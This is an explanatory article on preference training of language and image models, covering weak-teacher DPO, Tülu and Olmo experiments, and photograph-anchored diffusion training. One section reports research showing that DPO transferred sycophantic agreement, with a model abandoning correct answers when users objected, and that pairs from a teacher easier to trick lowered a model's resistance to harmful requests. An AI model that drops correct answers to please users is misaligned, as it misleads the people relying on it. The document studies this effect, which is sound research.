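When both answers had three headings, DPO barely changed the number of headings the model used, although SFT on answers with three headings reduced it. This shows the cancellation of shared features in practice, and none of the other experiments comes as close to isolating a shared artifact. But the test was cleaner than real preference data, because probably no other feature consistently distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

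Training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two pushed the model past three. In one of the paper's examples, the number of headings rose from 5 to 89, and nearly every word ended up in bold. This counts as a success under the experiment's definition of quality, but the answer is unreadable. A preference for three headings over two is compatible with an ideal of 3, 10 or 100, so the pair favours more headings without setting a limit. SFT on answers with nine headings also overshot, to 24.6, but SFT on answers with three moved the model towards three.

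Learned rewards can extrapolate in the same way. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) presents T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, even if all of them are poor, and then trains a program to maximise it. Suppose three clips, ranked from worst to best, show a simulated robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. A program that imitated the best clip would aim for 3 metres per second, but a reward that rises with speed fits the ranking and gives 5 metres per second a higher score than 3.

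On two simulated running and hopping tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, programs trained with T-REX significantly outperformed the demonstrations in every set the researchers tried. The paper doesn't make the same claim for its third movement task. Tasks like these suit extrapolation because moving faster remains an improvement well beyond the speeds demonstrated. Adding bold headings to a text, by contrast, soon stops improving it.

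### Training an 8B model on answers from a 3B model

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chat models. The original recipe takes answers from strong models with up to 72 billion (72B) parameters and uses GPT-4o to score them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took answers from only two small models. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one, since larger models in a family are usually better, and had no judge score the pairs.

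| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The best small-model pairs matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The 0.4-point lead in the benchmark average means little, because the researchers followed the Tülu team's practice of reporting the best of five runs with different random seeds. With another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the same small-model pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, and that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

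The main result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because Qwen 3B is not clearly weaker than Tülu, the model it helped to train. Qwen's average score is slightly higher, and on the MATH benchmark it scores 63.1 against Tülu's 31.2. Qwen is worse on only four of the eleven benchmarks. Tülu gained an average of 2.6 points on those four and 8.1 on the other seven, so much of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a teacher with better skills.

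Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models are a better test because the 1.5B model is worse than Tülu on nine benchmarks. Training on these pairs improved Tülu on eight of them. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the chosen answers came from a model that scores 66.2. The average gain over the nine benchmarks was 1.7 points, which is modest but fits the hypothesis.

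A weaker model can still answer some questions better than a stronger one. To rule this out, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3B model, so no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write. Its average score across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven. SFT on the same answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that the direction of the preference mattered, not just the extra training.

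In all these experiments, "weak" means weaker than the model being trained, or about as good as it. Answers rated near 4 out of 5 are mostly usable, so the results don't show what happens when both answers in a pair would fail a minimum standard.

### The gap and the quality of the chosen answer

Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 combinations. They built a dataset from each pair, again preferring the larger model's answers, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset separately. GPT-4o rated a sample of each Qwen model's answers from 1 to 5, which gave an average quality gap for each dataset. The trained model's benchmark average rose with this gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

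When the chosen answers came from the 1.5B model, training helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers would suggest. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the chosen answers being much worse than Tülu's own. Once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's, improving them further added little. This may partly reconcile the result with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that the chosen answer's quality had a dominant effect. That quality could matter a great deal until it reaches the trained model's level and much less beyond it, but neither study tested this directly.

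SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from models stronger than Tülu, and it helped more as those models got stronger. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's answers produced a smaller gain than the best DPO run with chosen answers from the 3B model. The comparison may understate what SFT can do, since Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned by imitating strong answers.

Two of the 21 datasets left Tülu worse than before. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. A pair of excellent answers can therefore be worse training data than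 a pair of mediocre ones.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts examples into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. One can picture each classifier's weights as an arrow. In the paper's set-up, one arrow classifies everything correctly, and the accuracy of any other depends only on its angle to the correct one:

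accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°.

An arrow at 90° to the correct one is therefore right half the time. Two teachers label random examples, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse one's. Where the teachers agree, the two labels are the same and their effects on the student cancel. On average, each update adds a small multiple of

better teacher − worse teacher

to the student's weights, with both teachers' arrows scaled to length 1. The better teacher has more of the correct direction in it, so the difference always has a positive component in that direction, however poor both teachers are.

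Suppose the weights have three components, one in the correct direction and two that only produce errors.

| Classifier | Correct direction | Error 1 | Error 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Better teacher | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 72.1% |
| Worse teacher | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 65.9% |
| Difference between the teachers | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 | – |
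| Student after adding 2.8 times the difference | 1.25 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 82.8% |

The student improves even though both teachers are worse than it is. Both teachers have error 1 to the same degree, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and the student's own error 1 stays at 0.60. The student becomes more accurate only because its correct component grows and outweighs that error more often. Better lighting in a picture can't outweigh a sixth finger in this way, because the finger is still visible.

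The theorem applies to a limited amount of training. If the student kept adding the difference, its arrow would end up pointing along the difference itself, and its accuracy would be only 75%.

It also requires the useful signal to exceed the harmful noise. Write α for the cosine of a classifier's angle to the correct arrow, which is the first component of a length-1 arrow in the table. The condition is

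(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · N,

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's existing errors. In the example, the left side is 0.16 × 0.36 = 0.058 and N is 0, so the condition holds. Suppose instead that only the better teacher had error 1, at a strength of 0.77, and that the teachers' accuracies were unchanged. N would then be 0.60 × 0.77 = 0.46, and the right side would be 0.37. The better teacher would still be better overall, but learning to prefer its labels would at first make the student worse, because it would reinforce the student's own error.

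Such an alignment is unlikely when there are many features and the teachers' errors point in random directions. Geng and colleagues consider a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. The left side is then about 0.096, and with more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet the condition.

The assumption of randomness is doubtful for language models, because they learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes. A mistake that both teachers make equally often would cancel out in the difference between them, so training would neither teach nor correct it. A mistake that the better teacher makes more often than the weaker one would do harm, especially if the student already tends to make it.

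### Bad habits that come with better answers

The safety tests in Geng and colleagues' appendix show a possible case. Qwen 3B is generally a better model than Qwen 1.5B, but it is easier to trick into answering harmful requests. On average, Qwen 3B scores 57.6 for resisting such tricks and Qwen 1.5B scores 71.1. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the difference between the two Qwen models can explain only part of the fall.

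Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a similar effect in OLMo-3-7B, a released chat model. Half of the model's roughly 260,000 preference pairs had a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers asked the model questions that it answered correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

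Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained a model with DPO only on pairs of answers from these two models, it gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Yet the training data contained no clear example of the behaviour. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, usually by asking the model to add facts it had missed. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the trained model learned mostly from the difference between the two Qwen models.

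Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This log-ratio resembles the one between winners and losers in Pukdee and colleagues' formula. Larger models tend to be more capable and more likely to give in, so the correlation may partly reflect the teachers' difference in capability.

Style can also become a shortcut when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a learner could pick the chosen answer from a single stylistic feature. If the feature appears in a share p of one model's answers and a share q of the other's, the accuracy is

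½ + ½ · |p − q|.

If one model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other in 40%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut. In practice, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. A simple classifier could perfectly separate chosen from rejected answers to maths problems from one pair of models using formatting alone.

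Curci and colleagues got much worse results with single pairs of models than Geng and colleagues had. When they trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, in which a language model had judged answers from many models, the student's average score rose by 4.8 points from 38.75. When they kept the same prompts but took answers from one pair of models at a time, the average change was −0.14 points. The two studies used different teachers and mostly different student models, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate. Geng and colleagues also tuned the amount of data for each dataset, whereas Curci and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps.

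Curci and colleagues also mixed answers from nine models, still without a judge. Three of the four models they trained improved more with this mix than they did on average with a single pair of source models. Gemma2-2B-it gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. This supports their explanation, but they also ranked the source models in the mix by benchmark scores rather than size, so variety may not be the only cause. The results were still well below those with judged data.

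### When imitation has stopped helping

The OLMo-3-7B team also used paired answers to train its reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3-32B made the supervised model worse, so the team used DPO to train it to prefer the same kind of output over much worse output from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT | After DPO |
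|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 |

The results vary by test, but the model made substantial gains on hard maths and programming. The gains support the claim that a model can learn from comparisons when it no longer learns from imitation. They are not evidence about weak chosen answers, because Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, scores 70.9 on AIME 2025 and is well ahead of the 7B model on most tests.

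For a second model line, which answers without written reasoning, the team combined pairs from two fixed models with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and found that each kind added to the gains from the other. Combining them is a sensible compromise given Curci and colleagues' findings on single pairs, but it didn't prevent the rise in sycophantic agreement.

### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

Most of these experiments used a model's size as a stand-in for the quality of its answers. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested this assumption against known correct answers for seven pairs of models. The larger model's accuracy was higher by about 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks and 6 to 8 on reasoning tasks. But in most pairs of answers both were wrong, and the test couldn't show whether the larger model's wrong answer was any better. A dataset's preferred answers can therefore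 be reliably better on average even though many of the individual labels are based only on model size.

In the same paper, Qwen3-8B scored 1.3 points lower on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, after being trained to prefer answers from ZeroSearch 7B, a model for search tasks, over those from ZeroSearch 3B. A gap between two weaker models in the same family therefore doesn't guarantee that training on their answers will improve a stronger model.

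*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested more directly whether the correctness of the answers matters. The researchers sampled answers to 3,500 maths problems from Nemotron-4B and used them to train Nemotron-8B with DPO. They built four datasets: one where the chosen answer was right and the rejected answer wrong, one where both were right, one where both were wrong, and one where the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected answer right. Nemotron-8B's maths accuracy rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% with all four datasets.

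Training on pairs of wrong answers thus helped slightly, as Yao and colleagues had found on other tasks. But training on pairs in which a wrong answer was chosen over a right one also helped slightly, so a preference for correct answers can't explain all of the gain. The chosen answers may have differed in some other useful way, such as clearer reasoning. Or training on almost any answers to these problems may have helped a little, and the same may be true of Yao and colleagues' results.

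## Image experiments: generated pairs against real photographs

A model can learn what a normal hand looks like from a photograph, but not from two generated pictures that both show six-fingered hands. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested training on pairs with a professional photograph as the preferred image and a damaged copy of it as the rejected one. They compared generators trained on these pairs with generators trained on Pick-a-Pic v2.

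### What preference training did to the images

Besides picking out flawed winners from Pick-a-Pic v2, Chen and colleagues measured images from generators that had already been through preference training.

The experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD-1.5), an older generator, measured texture and realism. The texture measure is the variance of an image's Laplacian, which is high when brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, as in hair or bark, and low when surfaces are smooth. The realism measure uses PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic's comparisons. PickScore rates each image twice, once with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with "CG render", and the difference is the realism score. Generators trained on preference pairs often improved in one respect, such as smoothness, without becoming consistently more realistic.

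The experiments on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD-3.5-M) included FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, with a learned reward. This training raised the preference score, an average of two reward models' scores, but made the images more uniform in style.

These results don't show that shared artifacts are the cause. A defect in both images largely cancels out of the training signal, so it shouldn't make pictures smoother. If training on pairs smooths the pictures, either the preferred images were smoother than the rejected ones or the training method had a side effect. The measures are also indirect. Grain and noise raise the texture score, and the realism score comes from a model trained on the votes in question. Counting malformed hands before and after training would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report such a count.

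*VisionReward* (2024) supports the idea that models pick up differences between winners and losers. It used yes-or-no questions to score 10,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs on 18 aspects of an image, and found that the preferences were biased on several of them. After Diffusion-DPO training on Pick-a-Pic, the larger generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) also showed biases on several aspects.

### Turning photographs into pairs

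Chen and colleagues built their pairs automatically:

1. They started with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3, a preference dataset that includes pictures from photography platforms. They kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness.
2. A detection network, U²-Net, marked the salient region of each photograph, meaning the part that draws the eye.
3. An inpainting model, which fills in a masked part of a picture, repainted that region from the caption. They used the SD-1.5 version, whose limited ability often made the repainted part look worse or match the caption less well.
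4. They dropped a pair unless the photograph's PickScore was at least 0.02 above the damaged copy's. This left 4,041 pairs.
5. They ranked the remaining photographs by PickScore and kept the top 512.

The process needed no human labels and would take about 52 hours on one graphics card, even if it repainted all 25,096 photographs.

If a photograph shows a woman holding a cup, her hand might have six fingers in the repainted copy, while the background stays the same. The features that the two versions share would cancel in the comparison, so the label would mostly be about the hand. Step 4 matters because repainting doesn't reliably cause visible damage, and this step removed 61% of the candidate pairs.

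Such pairs also carry risks. Pukdee and colleagues warned that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when one candidate is an edited version of the other. Likelihood displacement can be severe when the candidates are very similar, though the evidence for that comes from text.

### Two stages of training

A diffusion model can't readily calculate the probability of a finished image, so both training stages use how well it predicts noise instead. We add known noise to an image and have both the model in training and a frozen reference model predict that noise. We define G as the reference model's squared error minus the trained model's. A positive G means training has made the model better at predicting the noise in this image, which roughly corresponds to making the image more likely.

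Stage 1 moves the model towards the photographs in general. For each photograph, the model generates a picture of its own, and training reduces

max( m, G(own picture) − G(photograph) ), with m = −0.001.

If G is 0.0004 for the photograph and −0.0003 for the model's own picture, the photograph leads by 0.0007 and training keeps widening the gap. Once the lead reaches 0.001, the loss can't fall any further and the pair stops affecting the model. This loss comes from *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) and is based on a reward model that learns to tell photographs from generated pictures and a generator that learns to make them harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues explain that the best solution is the same for both, so training one network is enough.

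Stage 2 applies Diffusion-DPO to the photographs and their damaged copies. Its loss is

−log σ( K · [ G(photograph) − G(damaged copy) ] ),

where K is the constant β from DPO multiplied by the number of noise levels. With K at 1,000, a lead of 0.0007 gives a loss of 0.403, compared with 0.693 at the start. The push gets weaker as the lead grows but never stops completely. The reference model in this stage is a frozen copy of the model from the end of stage 1.

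Chen and colleagues say the order matters because photographs differ a lot from the generator's early outputs. If a photograph and its damaged copy are both very different from what the model produces, the model may learn little from comparing them.

### 512 pairs against 851,000

Diffusion-DPO can work well with generated pairs alone. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes the original experiment, which trained SDXL on more than 851,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic. The trained model's images were more appealing and matched their prompts better than the original SDXL's, even when the original used a second model to refine its output.

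Chen and colleagues used the same Pick-a-Pic pairs for their Diffusion-DPO baseline. The table gives the results for SD-3.5-M on DrawBench, a standard prompt set. The first four measures are models of human preference, DeQA estimates perceptual image quality, and the last estimates aesthetic appeal.

| Measure | SD-3.5-M before training | Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 generated pairs | Both stages, 512 photograph pairs |
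|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.70 | 22.80 |
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.30 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| HPSv3 | 10.03 | 10.79 | 12.77 |
| DeQA | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.55 |

The photographs gave better results than Diffusion-DPO on five of the six measures. The largest lead was on HPSv3, a reward model trained partly on photographs, which may therefore give higher scores to images that look photographic. The DeQA result is more striking, because Diffusion-DPO lowered image quality. It also did so on Parti-Prompts, a more varied set of prompts, where the DeQA score fell from 4.00 to 3.88 with Diffusion-DPO and rose to 4.20 with photographs.

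The age of the data may explain the drop. Pick-a-Pic's images come from generators older than SD-3.5-M, so even the preferred ones may look worse than SD-3.5-M's own images. SD-1.5 is about as old as those generators or older, and Diffusion-DPO raised its DeQA score slightly, from 3.70 to 3.78. But Chen and colleagues ran Diffusion-DPO on SD-3.5-M themselves, and different settings might have avoided the drop. The text experiments also showed that pairs of responses weaker than the model's own sometimes improve it.

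SD-1.5 trained on 512 different photographs for 1,600 steps in stage 1 and 1,000 steps in stage 2. Each step used 256 examples, so each photograph appeared about 800 times in the first stage and 500 times in the second. The method saves labels more than computation. Using 512 pairs worked better than using 256, but adding more brought diminishing returns.

Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare images for 60 prompts, 15 each for anime, concept art, paintings and photos. For each prompt, participants compared the photograph-trained SD-3.5-M with the original and with the Diffusion-DPO version, and the majority decided the winner. Participants preferred the photograph-trained model overall. On anime and concept art, where photographs might seem least useful, it beat the original on 22 of 30 prompts and the Diffusion-DPO version on 19 of 30. The second result is weak, because if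 two models were equally good and there were no ties, a given model would still win at least 19 of 30 prompts about 10% of the time.

### Were the photographs responsible?

When the researchers replaced Pick-a-Pic with photographs, they also changed the training method and how they selected images. Their further experiments with SD-1.5 help separate the effects of these changes.

| Training of SD-1.5 | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
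|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Photographs, stage 1 only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Photographs, stage 2 only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Photographs, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Photographs, both stages, no filters | 20.88 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 images, both stages | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular Civitai images, both stages | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

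The fairest comparison of the data is between Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic and stage 2 alone, because both use the Diffusion-DPO loss and start from the same model. Training on the generated pairs gave better preference scores, while training on the photographs gave better image quality. But one dataset is more than 1,600 times as large as the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of data.

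Stage 1 alone produced most of the gain in HPSv3, while stage 2 alone produced nearly all of the gain in DeQA. The DeQA result makes sense, since comparing intact and damaged pictures should improve image quality. The damage doesn't have to be confined to one region, though. When Chen and colleagues replaced the repainted copies with completely new SD-1.5 pictures made from the same captions, HPSv3 was slightly lower at 7.09 and DeQA slightly higher at 4.00.

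PickScore, which helps choose the photographs, was trained on people's choices between generated images, so the method still depends indirectly on the comparisons it is meant to replace. PickScore is also used to evaluate the result. Without any of the filters, the gain in PickScore fell from 0.39 to 0.23 and the gain in ImageReward fell from 0.22 to 0.06, well below Diffusion-DPO's 0.17. DeQA hardly changed, so the improvement in image quality doesn't depend on PickScore's selection, but much of the improvement in preference scores does.

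The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence against the case for photographs. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with two sets of generated images in place of photographs. One set came from Pick-a-Pic v2, and the other consisted of images that had attracted a lot of engagement on Civitai, a website for sharing AI-generated images. The Civitai images beat the photographs on all six measures, and the Pick-a-Pic images beat the photographs on every measure except DeQA.

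Training on Pick-a-Pic with ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised HPSv3 by 0.82, but two-stage training with selected images from the collection raised it by 1.87. Flaws in the images therefore can't be the main reason for Diffusion-DPO's modest preference scores. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* had already used the stage 1 loss on Pick-a-Pic images, taking as its examples the 500 that scored highest on a preference measure.

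Image quality, as measured by DeQA, stayed at its starting level when the winners came from Pick-a-Pic but rose when they were photographs or Civitai images. This fits the idea that the quality of the winners limits what a model can learn about quality. But the winners don't have to be real photographs, because carefully selected generated images worked at least as well.

The study shows that using a small set of good images as anchors can match or beat a very large set of comparisons on automated measures. It doesn't show that photographs are better than good generated images, or that shared artifacts caused the baseline's weaknesses. Photographs could still be the better choice for the newest generators, because it is harder to find generated images better than their own. Chen and colleagues tested generated winners only on SD-1.5, which is easy to surpass.

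Photographs can also be used after ordinary preference training. Applying the two stages to an SD-1.5 model already trained with Diffusion-DPO improved every measure, as did applying them to an SD-3.5-M model trained with FlowGRPO. This suggests that the earlier training had left something to learn, but an extra round of training with good generated images might have worked just as well.

### Conflicting labels as a rival explanation

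Pick-a-Pic pairs may teach less than they could because their labels give the model conflicting signals. This problem comes from defects that differ between the two images, not from artifacts they share. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* that one image may have better composition and the other better texture. If a person prefers the first, Diffusion-DPO rewards its poor texture along with its composition.

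To find pairs without such conflicts, Liu and colleagues scored the images with five reward models, some mainly reflecting appearance and others how well the image matches the prompt. All five models' scores matched the person's choice on only 176,999 of 851,293 pairs (20.79%). *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same percentage, probably from the same count, since the two papers share authors.

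The other 79% of pairs don't necessarily contain real conflicts, because reward models make mistakes. If each of the five models independently matched the human choice 73% of the time, all five would match it on about 21% of pairs, even if no image was better in one way and worse in another.

Liu and colleagues also prove that conflicts make training less steady. Take one quality, such as texture, and let p be the share of pairs in which the winner has the better texture. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the winner has the worse texture. If every update has size 1, the variance of the progress on texture is at least

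p · (1 − p) · (1 + 1)².

With p at 0.7, this is 0.84. Average progress is still positive, at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per update, and averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. The proof therefore explains why training might be inefficient, but not why it would converge to the wrong result.

Pairs in which each image is better in a different way can also be informative. When judges compared the well-lit picture with a malformed hand to the dull one with a normal hand, their choices showed how much they minded the malformed hand. A filter that keeps only pairs in which one image is better in every way would discard that comparison.

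Filtering still worked. Liu and colleagues first trained SD-1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on the agreed fifth of the data, then used the model to relabel the other pairs. They relabeled separately for different noise levels because the noisier early steps determine an image's layout and the later ones its details. If the model rated the original loser better with high confidence at a given noise level, the labels were swapped at that level. The table shows results on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, including results for Poly-DPO, a modified loss from Li and colleagues.

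| Training of SD-1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 20.57 | 0.250 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 0.297 | 20.95 | 0.261 |
| Diffusion-DPO, agreed fifth only | 0.563 | 21.15 | 0.273 |
| Agreed fifth, then two rounds of relabelling | 0.801 | 21.52 | 0.288 |
| Poly-DPO, all pairs | 0.679 | 21.48 | 0.283 |

The fifth of the pairs in which all five reward models gave the higher score to the image that the person chose was better training data than the whole collection. This filter doesn't remove shared artifacts, since a pair in which both images show six-fingered hands can still pass. Something other than shared artifacts must therefore have limited ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Conflicting labels are one candidate, but the filter probably also favours pairs with larger quality gaps, which could explain part of the gain.

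The reward models used for filtering are also among the measures of success. However, MPS, a preference model not used for filtering, also gave the model trained on the agreed fifth a higher score than the Diffusion-DPO model (10.55 compared with 10.14). The full method's advantage was less consistent with SDXL. On Parti-Prompts, for example, *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports a higher ImageReward score for Diffusion-DPO (1.05) than for its own method (0.98).

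### A different loss on the same pairs

Poly-DPO keeps all the pairs and their labels but changes how strongly each pair affects the model. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the correct order of a pair. The loss is

−log p + α · (1 − p),

and the strength of the resulting push is (1 − p) · (1 + αp). Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues got their best results on Pick-a-Pic with α at 8.

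| Model's probability for the correct order | Push with DPO | Push with Poly-DPO, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Poly-DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model is uncertain about, so a pair whose label contradicts what the model has learned from most other pairs has relatively less influence. This weighting improved preference scores and also results on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours. SD-1.5 scored 49.87 on GenEval with Poly-DPO and 43.00 with Diffusion-DPO.

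Pick-a-Pic's pairs thus contain useful information that ordinary Diffusion-DPO doesn't extract. But the gain doesn't prove that conflicting labels were the obstacle. Poly-DPO pushes the model harder on every pair in the table, so some of the improvement may come from stronger training. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) also reports better results with a changed loss that wasn't designed around conflicting labels. Its version of SDXL scored 0.86 on ImageReward for Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 0.76 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.51 for the original model.

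### Better generated images

Li and colleagues also built a new dataset, ViPO-Image-1M, of a million image pairs, mostly from recent generators. On this dataset, the best value of α was close to 0, so ordinary DPO worked about as well as their loss. They take this as evidence that the new labels are reliable and balanced.

Their experiments also suggest that the quality of the winners matters. SD-1.5's ImageReward score rose from 0.18 to 0.64 with Poly-DPO alone, to 0.84 when the model only imitated the winners, and to 1.02 when it imitated them before training with Poly-DPO. Chen and colleagues had also found that it helped to move the model towards good images before training it on comparisons.

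Training on the new dataset also improved anatomy. GPT-4o judged the bodies correct in 73.25% of the original SD-3.5-M's images for 400 prompts involving people. The share rose to 77.50% after training to imitate the winning images and to 85.25% after Poly-DPO. A fifth of the dataset's pairs were meant to teach anatomy. Li and colleagues made them by pairing images from many sources, including some selected for anatomical flaws, with new images from Seedream 3.0, a strong generator. An AI judge then chose the image with the more accurate person in each pair. Many of these pairs probably contrast a malformed body with a normal one, as the theory recommends. The model also trained on the other 800,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that contrast.

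## Other anchors: real video, rated photographs, revised answers and changed losses

Chen and colleagues used photographs as winners, so they knew before training began that one side of every pair was good. Other researchers have used real video in the same way, added photographs to a reward model's data, had a stronger model correct weak answers, or changed the loss to control what happens to the preferred output.

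### Real videos as winners

Video generators have trouble with moving bodies, and often every attempt at a prompt fails. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows three videos that one generator made from the same prompt, all with badly coordinated limbs. The researchers say annotators would find it hard to pick a winner among them. Their method uses a real video as the winner instead.

The researchers collected clips of everyday actions, such as eating, walking and sport, from the stock-footage site Pexels. They used a language model that can process video to filter out poor clips, had people check the rest, and used another model to write the captions. The generator, CogVideoX-5B, then made three videos from each caption. The researchers paired these with the real clip, treating the real clip as the winner, and trained the generator on the pairs with a version of DPO.

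Ten people judged the results on 18 test cases.

| System | Overall quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B before training | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| SFT on the real videos | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| VideoAlign (DPO on generated pairs) | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| LiFT (training with a learned reward) | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 |

The paper calls these figures win rates, but win rates among five systems would average 50%, and the overall figures average 65%. They are probably scores on the study's five-point scale, given as a percentage of the maximum. If so, RealDPO raised the generator's overall quality from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5.

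The generator's score fell when it was trained to imitate the real videos, but rose when it was trained to prefer them to its own failures. RealDPO's lead over VideoAlign suggests that using real videos as the preferred examples helps, but the two methods also differ in their data and labels. The test had only eighteen cases, and an automated judge gave a less clear result. It rated RealDPO above the original generator for motion on those cases (91.7 compared with 90.2), but slightly below it on a broader public test (89.5 compared with 89.9).

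### Rewards that separate reference images from generated ones

Researchers can also use good examples to train a reward model, which then scores the generator's own outputs. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on top of an existing image encoder to tell 500 target images from a generator's ordinary ones, without any preference labels. They then had the generator make ten images for each prompt and paired the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. They repeated this for up to three rounds, retraining the reward model each time.

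Fourteen volunteers preferred the trained SD-1.5's images to the original's 74.4% of the time. The trained model also scored higher on ImageReward (0.24) than SD-1.5 trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic (0.18), but with SDXL, Diffusion-DPO scored higher (1.03 compared with 0.89).

Both images in these training pairs come from the generator, so the target images affect training only through the scores. If all ten pictures of the woman with the cup show a hand with six fingers, the winner does too, however well the reward model recognises a normal hand. The reward model also receives the image without the prompt, so it can't penalise a beautiful picture of the wrong subject.

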